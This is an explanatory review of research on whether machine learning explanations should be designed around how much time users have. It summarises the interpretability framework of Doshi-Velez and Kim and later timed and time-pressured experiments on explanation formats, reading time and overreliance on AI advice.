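# How the time a user has affects the design of machine learning explanations

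## The hypothesis that explanations should fit the time available

A machine learning model turns inputs, such as a patient's symptoms, into an output, such as a suggested drug, often by a calculation too long for anyone to follow. An explanation is information that a user sees about why the model gave an output or how it works in general. It may be a set of if-then rules, a short list of the input features that affected the output most, or a similar past case. Researchers have invented many forms of explanation but know much less about which form suits which user. One proposal is to choose the form partly by how much time the user has.

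In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) list the user's available time among the features that might determine what kind of explanation a task needs. The paper, also titled *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposes a research programme and reports no experiments.

### What the list was for

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and they criticized the field for judging it by intuition. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in one application and inferred that it was interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few terms, and then looked for the best model in that class. Neither approach produces results that generalize to other applications. If a small decision tree helps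 doctors spot pneumonia, that doesn't show whether one would help a lawyer look for discrimination in lending.

Their remedy starts from an imaginary table in which each row is a real task, each column is a method of explanation, and each cell records how well people do the task with that method. One cell might hold the performance of doctors who use a decision tree of depth less than four to identify pneumonia in patients under 30. With enough cells filled in, matrix factorisation, a standard technique of the kind online shops use to guess what a customer will like, could compress the table. It gives every task *i* a short list of numbers *u*ᵢ and every method *j* a short list *v*ⱼ, chosen so that the product *u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ is close to the score in the cell. The positions in these lists are the "latent dimensions". Two tasks with similar numbers need similar explanations, however different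 their subjects, and a designer with a new task could predict which methods are promising before trying them all.

Filling every cell would take a lot of work because each one requires an experiment in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore hypothesized some of the dimensions in advance and proposed testing these hypotheses with less work. One of the hypothesized dimensions is the time the user has.

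### The entry on time

The "Time Constraints" entry opens with the question "How long can the user afford to spend to understand the explanation?" In its examples, a user must quickly understand a decision at the bedside or during the operation of a plant, but may be willing to spend hours fully understanding an explanation in scientific or anti-discrimination applications.

The paper compares tasks that give users different amounts of time. Preventing medical errors at the bedside and identifying inappropriate language on social media are seemingly unrelated, but both require someone to decide about one case, a patient or a post, in a relatively short time. A scientist who wants to understand the main characteristics of a large omics data set (measurements of very many genes, proteins or other molecules at once) has a more abstract goal and may have hours or days to inspect the model's output.

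The hypothesis covers users who have at least a little time to read, even in its fast cases. A person at a bedside or a control panel can still read something, although Doshi-Velez and Kim did not say how many seconds such a person has. They thought explanation unnecessary where no person takes part, as in their example of aircraft collision avoidance.

The entry's comparison of an omics scientist with a content moderator changes several features at once. The scientist has more time, but also wants general patterns, while the moderator wants a verdict on one post. If the two need different explanations, time may not be the reason. The entry also conflates the time a user has with the time a user is willing to spend. A scientist with a free day may spend only five minutes on an explanation, and it is then unclear which amount of time a designer should plan for.

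Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) renamed the factor "time budget" in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial at a machine learning conference the same year. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) called it "Time Limitation" and added that a simple explanation is preferable when a disaster is imminent, while one might prefer a more complex and exhaustive explanation when deciding on a loan. The original entry makes no such recommendation and leaves open whether the explanation that people grasp fastest is always the simplest.

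### Lipton's "reasonable time"

Lipton (2016) had brought time into the discussion a year earlier, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, when he tried to define what people mean by a transparent model. He suggested that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate the whole model at once. To do so, the person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He called this property simulatability. He conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude.

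Thirty seconds and a full day differ by a factor of 2,880, or between three and four orders of magnitude, so the vagueness Lipton was willing to accept is about as wide as the whole range that interested Doshi-Velez and Kim. The same model can therefore be simulatable for one user and not for another who has less time. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), people worked through small models by hand, and a neural network took some of them more than 30 minutes. The paper concludes that neural networks are not simulatable when time is short, though they might be for an analyst with a free afternoon.

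Lipton also noticed that a large model can make a single prediction in few steps. A full decision tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but each prediction uses only ten of them. Someone in a hurry can follow one path through the tree, though studying the whole tree would take far longer. The time a user needs therefore depends on what they want to know about the model.

### The other dimensions

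Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the scope of an explanation as a separate factor. A *global* explanation covers the patterns in a whole model, such as the key features that govern how galaxies form, and a *local* one gives the reasons for a single decision, such as rejecting a loan application. Another factor is *incompleteness*. They held that people need explanations when nobody has written down everything that matters about a problem, such as every way a self-driving car could fail, and that the explanation needed may vary with which part is missing and how much. The last factor related to the task is the user's *expertise*. Experts may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

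A second list describes explanations in terms of cognitive chunks, the pieces of an explanation that the user handles as single items. Explanations differ in the form and number of their chunks. A chunk may be a raw feature, a derived concept such as "neurological disorder", or a prototype, meaning a typical example. Chunks can also have structure, as when an explanation first defines a new concept and then uses it in its rules. The last two items on the list are how chunks combine (for instance, whether a higher value always pushes the output the same way) and how well people understand statements of uncertainty.

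Time can affect design only through the items in this second list, because these are the things a designer can change. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not work out how time would affect them. Psychology offers a partial mechanism.

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and handles information during a task. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* recounts that George Miller estimated its capacity at seven chunks, give or take two, and that Nelson Cowan later revised this to four, give or take one. Researchers still dispute how to define and measure the limit, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory. Some of it comes from the difficulty of the task itself, and *Transforming clinical reasoning*, an article on AI in medicine, gives the example of weighing several possible diagnoses at once. Some also comes from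 filtering out irrelevant information, so a cluttered explanation increases the load.

What counts as one chunk depends on the person. Kim and Doshi-Velez showed their audience the strings LMCI, AIU and PSNI next to ICML, UAI and NIPS. Both sets contain the same letters, but a machine learning researcher recognizes the second set as three conferences and needs to remember only three things. *Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (2022) describes the general principle that working memory treats a learned pattern of knowledge, or schema, as a single item however complex it is, and that people build larger schemas out of smaller ones.

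The hypothesis about time does not follow from the capacity limit alone, because a scientist with a week has no more room in working memory than a doctor with a minute. But the scientist can take the explanation in pieces, make notes, and build new schemas that group twenty separate items into three or four. If this is right, a short time limit should do the most harm when an explanation has many unfamiliar chunks, and little harm when the chunks are few or familiar. Newly defined concepts take effort to learn but save effort afterwards, so they might slow down a hurried reader and help one who has hours. The effects of time and expertise would then be hard to separate, because an expert already has the schemas that a novice needs time to build.

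### Why cheap experiments might be enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels at which researchers can evaluate an explanation. In *application-grounded* evaluation, real experts do all or part of the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients using the explanation, and the researcher measures whether they do better. In *human-grounded* evaluation, people, who can be laypeople, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a formal measure, such as the depth of a tree, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, and involves no people. According to the tutorial, the more valid levels of evaluation also cost more.

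Testing the hypothesis about time requires people, because nobody can tell from the number of rules how long a reader will take over them. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that the middle level of evaluation would be enough, and their example of a question suited to it was which explanations people understand best under severe time constraints. An experimenter could invent an abstract task and keep its complexity fixed while changing the time and the explanation. One such task is *forward simulation*, in which participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. Participants need no medical training, so the experimenter can recruit many of them at modest cost. Doshi-Velez's group later ran experiments of this general kind. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) timed people as they used rules, and *Accuracy-Time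 Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) added countdown timers.

The argument assumes that the time available affects people solving an invented puzzle roughly as it affects clinicians on a ward. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not take this for granted, and listed as an open problem which factors a simplified task must preserve. Expertise is an obvious concern. If clinicians' schemas let them read a long explanation quickly, a hospital may learn little from a layperson's difficulties with it.

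### Deadlines, stress and unread explanations

Such experiments also have to distinguish time constraints from time pressure. A time constraint is a limit on how long the user can spend understanding an explanation and deciding. Time pressure is the stress a person feels when the limit seems too tight. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, took this distinction from the psychologists Ordóñez and Benson when they planned a study of clinicians who search the medical literature. They allowed 3, 6 or 9 minutes per question. Clinicians in an earlier study had needed 6.1 minutes on average. From the spread of those times, *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, which reports the finished study, estimates that the limits would create pressure on 84%, 50% and 16% of questions respectively. Every question therefore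 had a time constraint, but on many of them the clinicians should not have felt time pressure.

The difference between a time constraint and time pressure matters because pressure may affect how well people read as well as how long they read. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier research in which stress reduced vigilance, working memory and the use of available information. The entry in Doshi-Velez and Kim's list is about the time constraint. An explanation might fail under a deadline because it was too long, or because a stressed person could not take in even a short one, and a designer would respond differently to each.

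A further complication is that many systems give advice along with the explanation. "Give this drug" is advice, and the reasons for it are the explanation. A user who is short of time can take the advice and skip the reasons. When the advice is good, this saves time without making the decision worse. When it is bad, the result is overreliance, which means following AI advice that is wrong or not the best available. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) observes that adding explanations does not appear to reduce overreliance, and that some studies suggest they increase it. Because users can follow good advice without reading the reasons, a fast and correct answer is poor evidence that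 they understood anything. An experiment that changes only when or whether the advice appears is at best an indirect test of the hypothesis, because the explanation stays the same.

### What the hypothesis predicts

Suppose that *P*(*e*, *t*) is how well users do a task with explanation *e* when they have time *t*. The hypothesis predicts that the explanation with the highest *P* changes as *t* changes. The best explanation for a user with 30 seconds should differ from the best one for a user with a day, even when the task, the model and the user's expertise are the same. (The two durations are only illustrations.)

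The hypothesis depends on the best explanation changing with the time available. Long explanations take longer to read than short ones, and people usually do worse when they have to hurry, but both could be true even if one explanation were best at every time budget. If users do better with five rules than with fifty at 30 seconds, but better with fifty after an hour, a designer needs to know how long the user has. If they do better with five rules at both times, the designer can use five rules everywhere, and the hypothesis is weaker. A tie after an hour would have much the same practical effect, since the short version would then be a safe choice for everyone.

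Doshi-Velez and Kim offered all this as conjecture, in a list they described as non-exhaustive, and had no data on time to support it. None of the researchers whose work Guidotti and colleagues reviewed a year later had run a real experiment on how long people need to understand an explanation, though some had used the size of a model as a stand-in for its complexity.

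## Experiments that measure the time and effort explanations take

Researchers can study time by letting people take as long as they like over an explanation and recording how long they take. Such an experiment can show what makes an explanation slow to use, which lets a designer estimate what will fit into a given time. Because there is no deadline, it can't show directly which explanation serves a hurried user best.

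Doshi-Velez, Kim and several colleagues began this work soon after proposing their list. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues timed people on a single task in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018). Lage and colleagues extended the design to three tasks.

### The alien experiments

Lage and colleagues asked about fictional aliens so that no participant would have prior knowledge of the subject. In the recipe version, participants read that a machine learning system had identified what each alien liked to eat in various settings, such as at the weekend. In the clinical version, the system had identified which drugs suited each alien's symptoms. Every question concerned a different alien, so participants could not use what they learned about one to answer questions about another.

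The explanation was a decision set, a list of separate if-then rules. Readers can scan it for the rule that applies and skip the rest. One rule led from "rainy and grumpy or calm" to "dairy or vegetables". The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble machine-made ones, which let them change one property at a time.

Participants did three tasks. In the *simulation* task, they predicted the system's recommendation from the facts about an alien and the rules. In the *verification* task, they also saw a recommendation and judged whether it agreed with the rules. In the *counterfactual* task, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change their verdict on the recommendation.

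Each of the six experiments varied one of three aspects of the rules in one of the two versions. The first aspect was size, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output. The second was the number of cognitive chunks (1, 3 or 5), which here meant combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. Some explanations gave each chunk a name and its own line, such as "windy" for "checking the news or coughing", an example from Narayanan and colleagues. Others spelled out the combination wherever it was needed. The third aspect was how often the same input conditions appeared.

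The researchers recruited 150 people online for each experiment, 900 in all, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second. They excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and six people who spent over five minutes on one question. That left 367 people, so the results come from people who could already do the task reasonably well.

### What a chunk and a line cost

Lage and colleagues estimated how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

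| Change to the explanation | Clinical version | Recipe version |
|---|---|---|
| One more chunk | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Naming the chunks (a single cost, however many there are) | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 (not significant) | 0.9 (not significant) |

In the clinical version, going from one chunk to five adds about 24 seconds (4 × 6.04), and going from two lines to ten adds about 9 seconds (8 × 1.17). Each extra chunk therefore adds about as much time as five extra lines.

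The comparison slightly exaggerates how much more time a chunk takes than a line. The researchers made every chunk necessary for the answer so that nobody could skim past it, but readers could often skip an extra line. Each concept that readers had to work through added six seconds, while each extra rule to scan added one.

The delay from naming chunks was surprising. Narayanan and colleagues had predicted that names would save time, but they too found that people did better with one long line than with several simpler ones. Each named chunk needs an extra line for its definition, but at about a second per line, three definitions account for only three or four of the 13 extra seconds. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions may also make the rules harder to scan. Participants also had little chance to benefit from learning a name, since each named chunk appeared only twice before they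 moved on to a new alien. The result is good evidence against introducing new terms to someone in a hurry, but weak evidence about terms the user will meet again.

Suppose a designer finds that users of a draft explanation finish with ten seconds to spare. At the clinical rates, the designer could add eight lines, or one chunk and three lines, but not two chunks. The designer should also consider what users have to work out, because in the clinical experiment on size, counterfactual questions took 21 seconds longer than simulation, more than twice the time eight extra lines would add.

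The designer has to time the draft first, because these figures show only how much time a change adds. Lage and colleagues subtracted each participant's average time before the analysis, so the estimates don't show whether a whole explanation takes twenty seconds or two minutes. They also timed only correct answers, so the estimates leave out people who got lost in a hard explanation and answered wrongly. They seem to have swapped the labels of the recipe and clinical versions somewhere, since their text reports a significant effect of size only in the recipe version, but their table has stronger evidence in the clinical column. This is a smaller problem that mainly affects the estimate of how much time naming adds, because the other figures are similar in both versions.

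### Whether delays would become errors

No change to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this was because their instructions led participants to put accuracy first and take the time they needed. They expected that if participants had limited time, the effects on response time would become effects on accuracy.

The figures are useful for hurried users only if this expectation is right, and none of the six experiments tested it. In the pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers asked for quick answers or set a time limit, because people preferred to answer as time ran out than risk giving no answer. But the researchers reported no comparison of simple and complex explanations under the limit. People in a hurry may also change their method. If they stop reading at the first rule that seems to apply, ten more lines won't affect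 them, but if they skip a definition, they may get every answer wrong.

Even if delays do turn into errors, the hypothesis about time is right only if longer explanations also work better when users have plenty of time. The alien experiments could hardly have shown such a benefit, because the extra lines contained little that participants needed.

### How long people choose to read

The alien tasks were impossible without the rules, but when people can answer without reading the explanation, many barely look at it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant saw a table of facts about a student and made a first choice, then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final one. One group saw only the suggestion. The other groups also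 saw how much each fact had counted, as highlighting in the table, as a bar chart or as text.

People took 1.9 times as long to make the final choice with highlighting as with the suggestion alone, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. All three explanations contained the same kind of information, so the format alone can double the time. The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers tested the chart and the text in a later round, with a different model producing the suggestions.

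Participants had no deadline, but they made half of their final choices in less than six seconds. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of the participants who received it missed it. In that test, the AI always agreed with the participant's first choice. Across the whole study, participants spent 54% as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They seem to have read closely mainly when they expected to learn something. Designers may therefore have to plan for users who spend only a few seconds on an explanation, even when they have much more time.

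Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over twenty seconds. Harder cases probably took longer, so slow reading may not have caused the errors. When the AI disagreed with the participant, text, the slowest format, multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 6.5. But text did little to help participants with no experience of AI tell good advice from bad. They switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and in 73% when it was wrong.

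Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that people responded much more slowly after reading extremely persuasive explanations than after reading others of similar length and reading level. They gave 320 people predictions by a language model, GPT-4o, about whether someone earned a high income or would pass a course. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read a paragraph of explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. For the extreme style, the researchers asked the model to use propaganda and logical fallacies. Response times varied widely from person to person, and accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the conditions.

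These times leave out much of the reading, because the text appeared word by word and the clock started only when all of it was on the screen. At the average delay of about a sixteenth of a second per word, a 150-word explanation takes over nine seconds to appear. Those seconds also matter to someone at a bedside, so the experiment understates how much longer a written explanation takes than a bare prediction.

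### When checking is worth the time

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest why people read so selectively. In their account, a person chooses between engaging with the task and accepting the AI's answer. Engaging means solving the task alone or checking the answer, which takes time and effort. Accepting the answer takes almost none, but fails when the AI is wrong. They argue that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough, relative to the benefit of being right, for people to bother.

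Five studies tested the account with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about one time in five. Its explanation was the path it had taken, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, because following a highlighted line is much easier than solving such a maze.
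- When the researchers wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right"), people overrelied more than with highlighting, and about as much as with no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.
- Offered a choice between working with and without the explanation, people gave up more pay for it when the maze was harder or the explanation easier to read.

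The payments allow a rough estimate of how much time checking the AI's answer is worth to a participant. Participants typically received $4 for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a correct answer earns a 50-cent bonus, a check that always finds the right exit earns an extra 10 cents on average, as much as 30 seconds of pay. With a one-cent bonus, the same check is worth less than a second of pay.

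If other work is waiting and each second is worth twice as much, the longest check worth making falls from 30 seconds to 15. At the rates in the alien experiments, 15 seconds is enough time for two or three chunks. Under a strict deadline, by contrast, a 20-second check is useless to someone who has ten seconds, however much the answer matters. In both cases, slow explanations should be the first ones people stop checking. Quick explanations might even become more valuable, because a hurried person has no time to solve the problem alone. The account therefore predicts that the advantage of quick explanations over slow ones grows as time shrinks.

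This is an inference, because Vasconcelos and colleagues count time as part of the burden of checking but set no deadline, and they varied how hard checking was only by changing the mazes and the explanations. Their quick explanation also worked better than the slow one in both the medium and the large mazes, so their results don't suggest that people with more time would do better with the slow one. Mazes are also an unusually favourable case, because a path through a wall is visibly wrong. A list of influential features, like the one Spillner and colleagues used, doesn't make errors visible in this way, and a reader can study it for a long time without learning whether the advice is good.

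### Putting a price on time

In the maze and alien experiments, the slower explanation contained no extra information. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, studied explanations that do become more informative as they become more demanding. A sparse linear model, which uses a few features and gives each a fixed weight, causes the least cognitive load but is the least accurate. A generalized additive model, which draws a curve for each feature, is more accurate but harder to take in. COGAM is a compromise between them, designed to keep most of the accuracy at a lower load. The researchers estimated load by counting visual chunks and, according to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, calibrated the count against users' reading times. A designer could in principle use such a scale to pick the most accurate explanation that users can read in the time available.

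Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, put the trade-off into a formula. They built a computer model of a person who predicts an AI's output with the help of either a decision tree or a list of weights to multiply and add. The simulated person chooses the strategy *s* with the highest value

*V*(*s*) = *U*(*s*) − *γ* · *T*(*s*),

where *U* is the chance of a correct answer, *T* is the expected reasoning time and *γ* is the cost of a second. If one strategy is more accurate and another is faster, the faster one wins once *γ* exceeds the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in time. With a gap of two percentage points and two seconds, for instance, the choice flips when a second costs more than one percentage point of accuracy.

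In the simulations, reasoning with weights was slightly more accurate than following the tree on a wine-quality task, but simulated users who met both kinds of explanation preferred the tree because it took 9.1 seconds instead of 11.1. Raising *γ* also made them consider fewer features and answer less accurately. However, the times are partly assumptions. The researchers allowed one second for each item read and two for each mental calculation, and they fitted the model to people's answers, not to their response times. The model reproduced human accuracy well, which supports its account of how people reason more than its time estimates.

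In the experiment behind the model, 340 people made some predictions with the explanation on the screen and others from memory. Those who had learned the tree fell from 75% correct with it on the screen to 64% from memory on the wine task, and from 79% to 64% on a task about mushrooms. Those who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on the screen. From memory, they did better than the tree group on the wine task, 72% to 64%. On the mushroom task, the tree was clearly better than the weights when people could see the explanation. Someone who can study a model in advance but has no time to consult it when deciding may therefore need a different explanation from someone who can look at it during the decision.

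## Experiments that put users under a deadline

Few experimenters have varied both the explanation and the time people have for it, which is necessary to test the hypothesis about time directly. Most researchers who impose a deadline vary when or whether people receive AI advice, and either keep the explanation the same or leave it out.

### Aliens against the clock

Lage and colleagues expected that a time limit would turn slow answers in their alien task into wrong ones. Swaroop and colleagues adapted the task and added on-screen timers. Participants acted as doctors and chose a medicine for each alien from its symptoms and a set of if-then rules. Each alien had two correct medicines. The better one, which addressed more of the symptoms, earned a full point, and the other earned half a point.

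The AI advice named a medicine and gave a one-line explanation, an intermediate symptom that led to that medicine under the rules. All advice came with this explanation, so the experiments varied only when people saw the two together. With *AI-before*, people saw the advice with the question. With *AI-after*, they answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A mixed group got AI-before, AI-after or no advice at random for each alien, and a smaller group never got advice. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so a person who always followed it would average 0.70 points.

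Participants under time pressure saw one clock for the whole shift and another that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned red at zero and continued into negative numbers, but participants didn't have to stop. The comparison group worked for the same total time without clocks. The experiments therefore tested the stress of a visible deadline more than a real shortage of time.

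In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the clocks. Overreliance with AI-before was 0.51 without them and 0.56 with them, which is not a significant difference. But people who had worked a timed shift stayed fast after the clocks disappeared, so their later untimed shifts were no longer a fair comparison. In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute shift, either with or without clocks:

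| Group | Seconds per alien, without → with clocks | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| AI-before | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| AI-after | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Mixed | 76 → 54 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

As Lage and colleagues had expected, the people without advice worked through the rules in half the time and got many more answers wrong.

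Advice prevented most of this loss, but people with AI-before followed bad advice significantly more often under pressure, by 18 percentage points. Their accuracy hardly fell because the advice was suboptimal in only about 40% of cases. They therefore accepted about seven more poor recommendations per hundred aliens, and some of those still earned half a point.

Without clocks, the three groups with advice did not differ significantly in speed, accuracy or overreliance. With clocks, people with AI-before were significantly faster than people with AI-after and overrelied more, at similar accuracy. Time pressure changed how the designs compared, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim predicted for explanations, although these designs differed only in when the advice arrived. The clocks themselves may account for part of the 14-second gap, since people with AI-after got a new 20-second limit after their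 first answer.

### Throughput against errors

A designer can compare AI-before and AI-after by estimating the points each would earn in a 20-minute shift under time pressure. At 41 seconds per case, a person with AI-before completes about 29 cases and earns about 22 points (29.3 × 0.74). At 55 seconds per case, a person with AI-after completes about 22 cases and earns about 17 points (21.8 × 0.76). If there are always more cases waiting, a person with AI-before earns about five more points.

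The person with AI-before also misses more points through wrong or second-best choices, 7.6 compared with 5.2 for the person with AI-after. AI-after is the better choice if a missed point does more than about twice as much harm as an earned point does good, and if leaving a case untreated does no harm.

If the number of cases is fixed at twenty, users take under 14 minutes and score 14.8 points with AI-before, and take over 18 minutes and score 15.2 points with AI-after. The designer then has to decide whether a gain of 0.4 points justifies over four extra minutes. The gain may not be real, because the difference in accuracy was not significant.

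Whether AI-before or AI-after is better may also depend on the person. People who overrelied in the first half of the shift tended to overrely in the second half too. In Swaroop and colleagues' analysis of the mixed group under pressure, overreliers scored 55% on hard questions with AI-before and 70% with AI-after. The other participants were about equally accurate with both, and faster with AI-before. A system could in principle track how someone uses advice and delay it for those who accept it too readily. The evidence is thin, since it comes from an exploratory analysis of perhaps two dozen overreliers.

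### Varying the explanation too

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) came closer to testing the hypothesis, because it combined a time limit with different explanations. The 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. They answered, saw an AI's verdict, and answered again, as in AI-after. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw the words that had most influenced it highlighted, and a third also read a short justification written by ChatGPT. Everyone judged some reviews with a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer, and others with the same bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds.

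Haduong and Smith measured how often people with a wrong first answer switched when the AI was right, and how often people with a right first answer kept it when the AI was wrong. Without the time limit, people who saw the generated text did best on both measures. With the limit, both measures fell significantly in this group, and its advantage disappeared. Highlighting made people less willing to accept good advice even without the limit, and the highlighting group also did worse with the limit. People who saw no explanation accepted good advice about as often with the limit as without it, but gave up right answers more often.

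Text was also the slowest format in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, where people had no deadline, so the text group's fall in accuracy is what one would expect if slow explanations lose most when time is short, as the hypothesis suggests. However, Haduong and Smith tested the fall within each group and did not test whether it was larger for text than for the other explanations. The text group also still had the highest average accuracy over all conditions.

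People also probably had enough time to read. They took an average of 20 seconds with the time limit and 30 without it, so many finished with time to spare. Haduong and Smith attribute the results to rushing and think participants relied on the AI, as one participant admitted doing. Greater reliance would explain why people abandoned right answers, but it should also have made them accept good advice more often, and the text group accepted it less often. That group seems to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, so a shorter text might not have helped.

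The researchers produced the text by telling ChatGPT which verdict to defend in fewer than 50 words, and it could have defended the opposite verdict just as readily. A reader might notice a weak argument, but could learn nothing from it about how the AI had classified the review.

The participants also judged some reviews under a threat of losing 80 cents for each wrong answer. On these reviews, they took 40% longer to give their first answer, and those with highlighting became more willing to accept good advice. A designer cannot assume that an explanation that works under a time limit will also work under a financial penalty, or vice versa.

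Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, also varied both time and information. Their participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, with either 12 or 25 seconds for each decision. The system's transparency, meaning how much it revealed about the automation, was either high or low. Participants used the advice more accurately with high transparency and less accurately with 12 seconds, but high transparency did not offset the harm of the shorter limit.

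This result gives the hypothesis little support, because the fuller display seems to have been better at both time limits. But 12 and 25 seconds are close together compared with the minutes and days that Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind, and a display that people can read in 12 seconds is unlikely to be worth an hour's study.

### One limit for everyone

Some experimenters vary the explanation but give everyone the same amount of time. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants checked factual claims with an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or neither. After five minutes the explanation disappeared and they had to decide. This design can show which explanation works best at five minutes, but not whether another would work better at one minute or thirty.

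*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) has the same difficulty. In the study, 32 physicians in Vienna had four hours to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from paper records. For each patient, the physician made an estimate, saw a computer's estimate and then made a final one. For about half the patients, the computer's estimate came with a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced it most.

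The researchers compared the two versions by their *weight on advice*, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A physician who starts at 40%, sees advice of 70% and settles on 50% has moved 10 of the 30 points toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.33. The median weight was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, which is not a significant difference. In 30% of cases the physicians did not move, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway to the advice.

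Laxar and colleagues suggest that time pressure left the physicians too little opportunity to question the advice. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because every physician had the same, fairly generous limit of about four minutes per patient, and the median physician used about three. The chart was also a poor test of explanations. The researchers had generated its values at random, and some of its factors were fictional, so a physician who studied it carefully had reason to give the advice less weight. Yet when asked long afterwards, those who remembered the two systems rated their trust in the one with the chart at 7 out of 10 and in the other at 4. An explanation can apparently make people think they trusted a system more without making them follow its advice more.

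### Pathologists with ten seconds

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) varied the time that professionals had, but not the explanation. Its 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate always came with typical examples and marks on the cells the AI had detected. For half the images in each round, a countdown limited participants to ten seconds per image.

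With the AI and a countdown, the experts were off by 12.2 percentage points on average, compared with 13.6 when they worked alone without a countdown. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since everyone used the AI in the second round.

Rosbach and colleagues looked for harm from bad advice by counting the cases in which wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether a sample was above or below 25% tumour cells. That percentage is a threshold for one kind of DNA test. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and the same number without it, but the experts' average error in these cases was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. The researchers ran no significance test on so few cases, so the difference in size is tentative.

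Measured reliance also rose under the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a variant of weight on advice that counts any movement from the first estimate, even away from the advice. The figure could therefore rise if the countdown made estimates less steady, even if users relied no more on the AI. But the AI's estimate also had more weight under the countdown in a separate regression (0.48 instead of 0.41), which makes a real increase more likely.

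### Why hurry can raise or lower reliance

The pathologists and the people with AI-before relied more on AI when hurried. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that a shortage of time can also make people rely on it less. In a spatial reasoning task and a counting task, they separately varied the time people had to study a problem before giving a first answer and the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion before giving a final one. They did not vary the explanation. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task.

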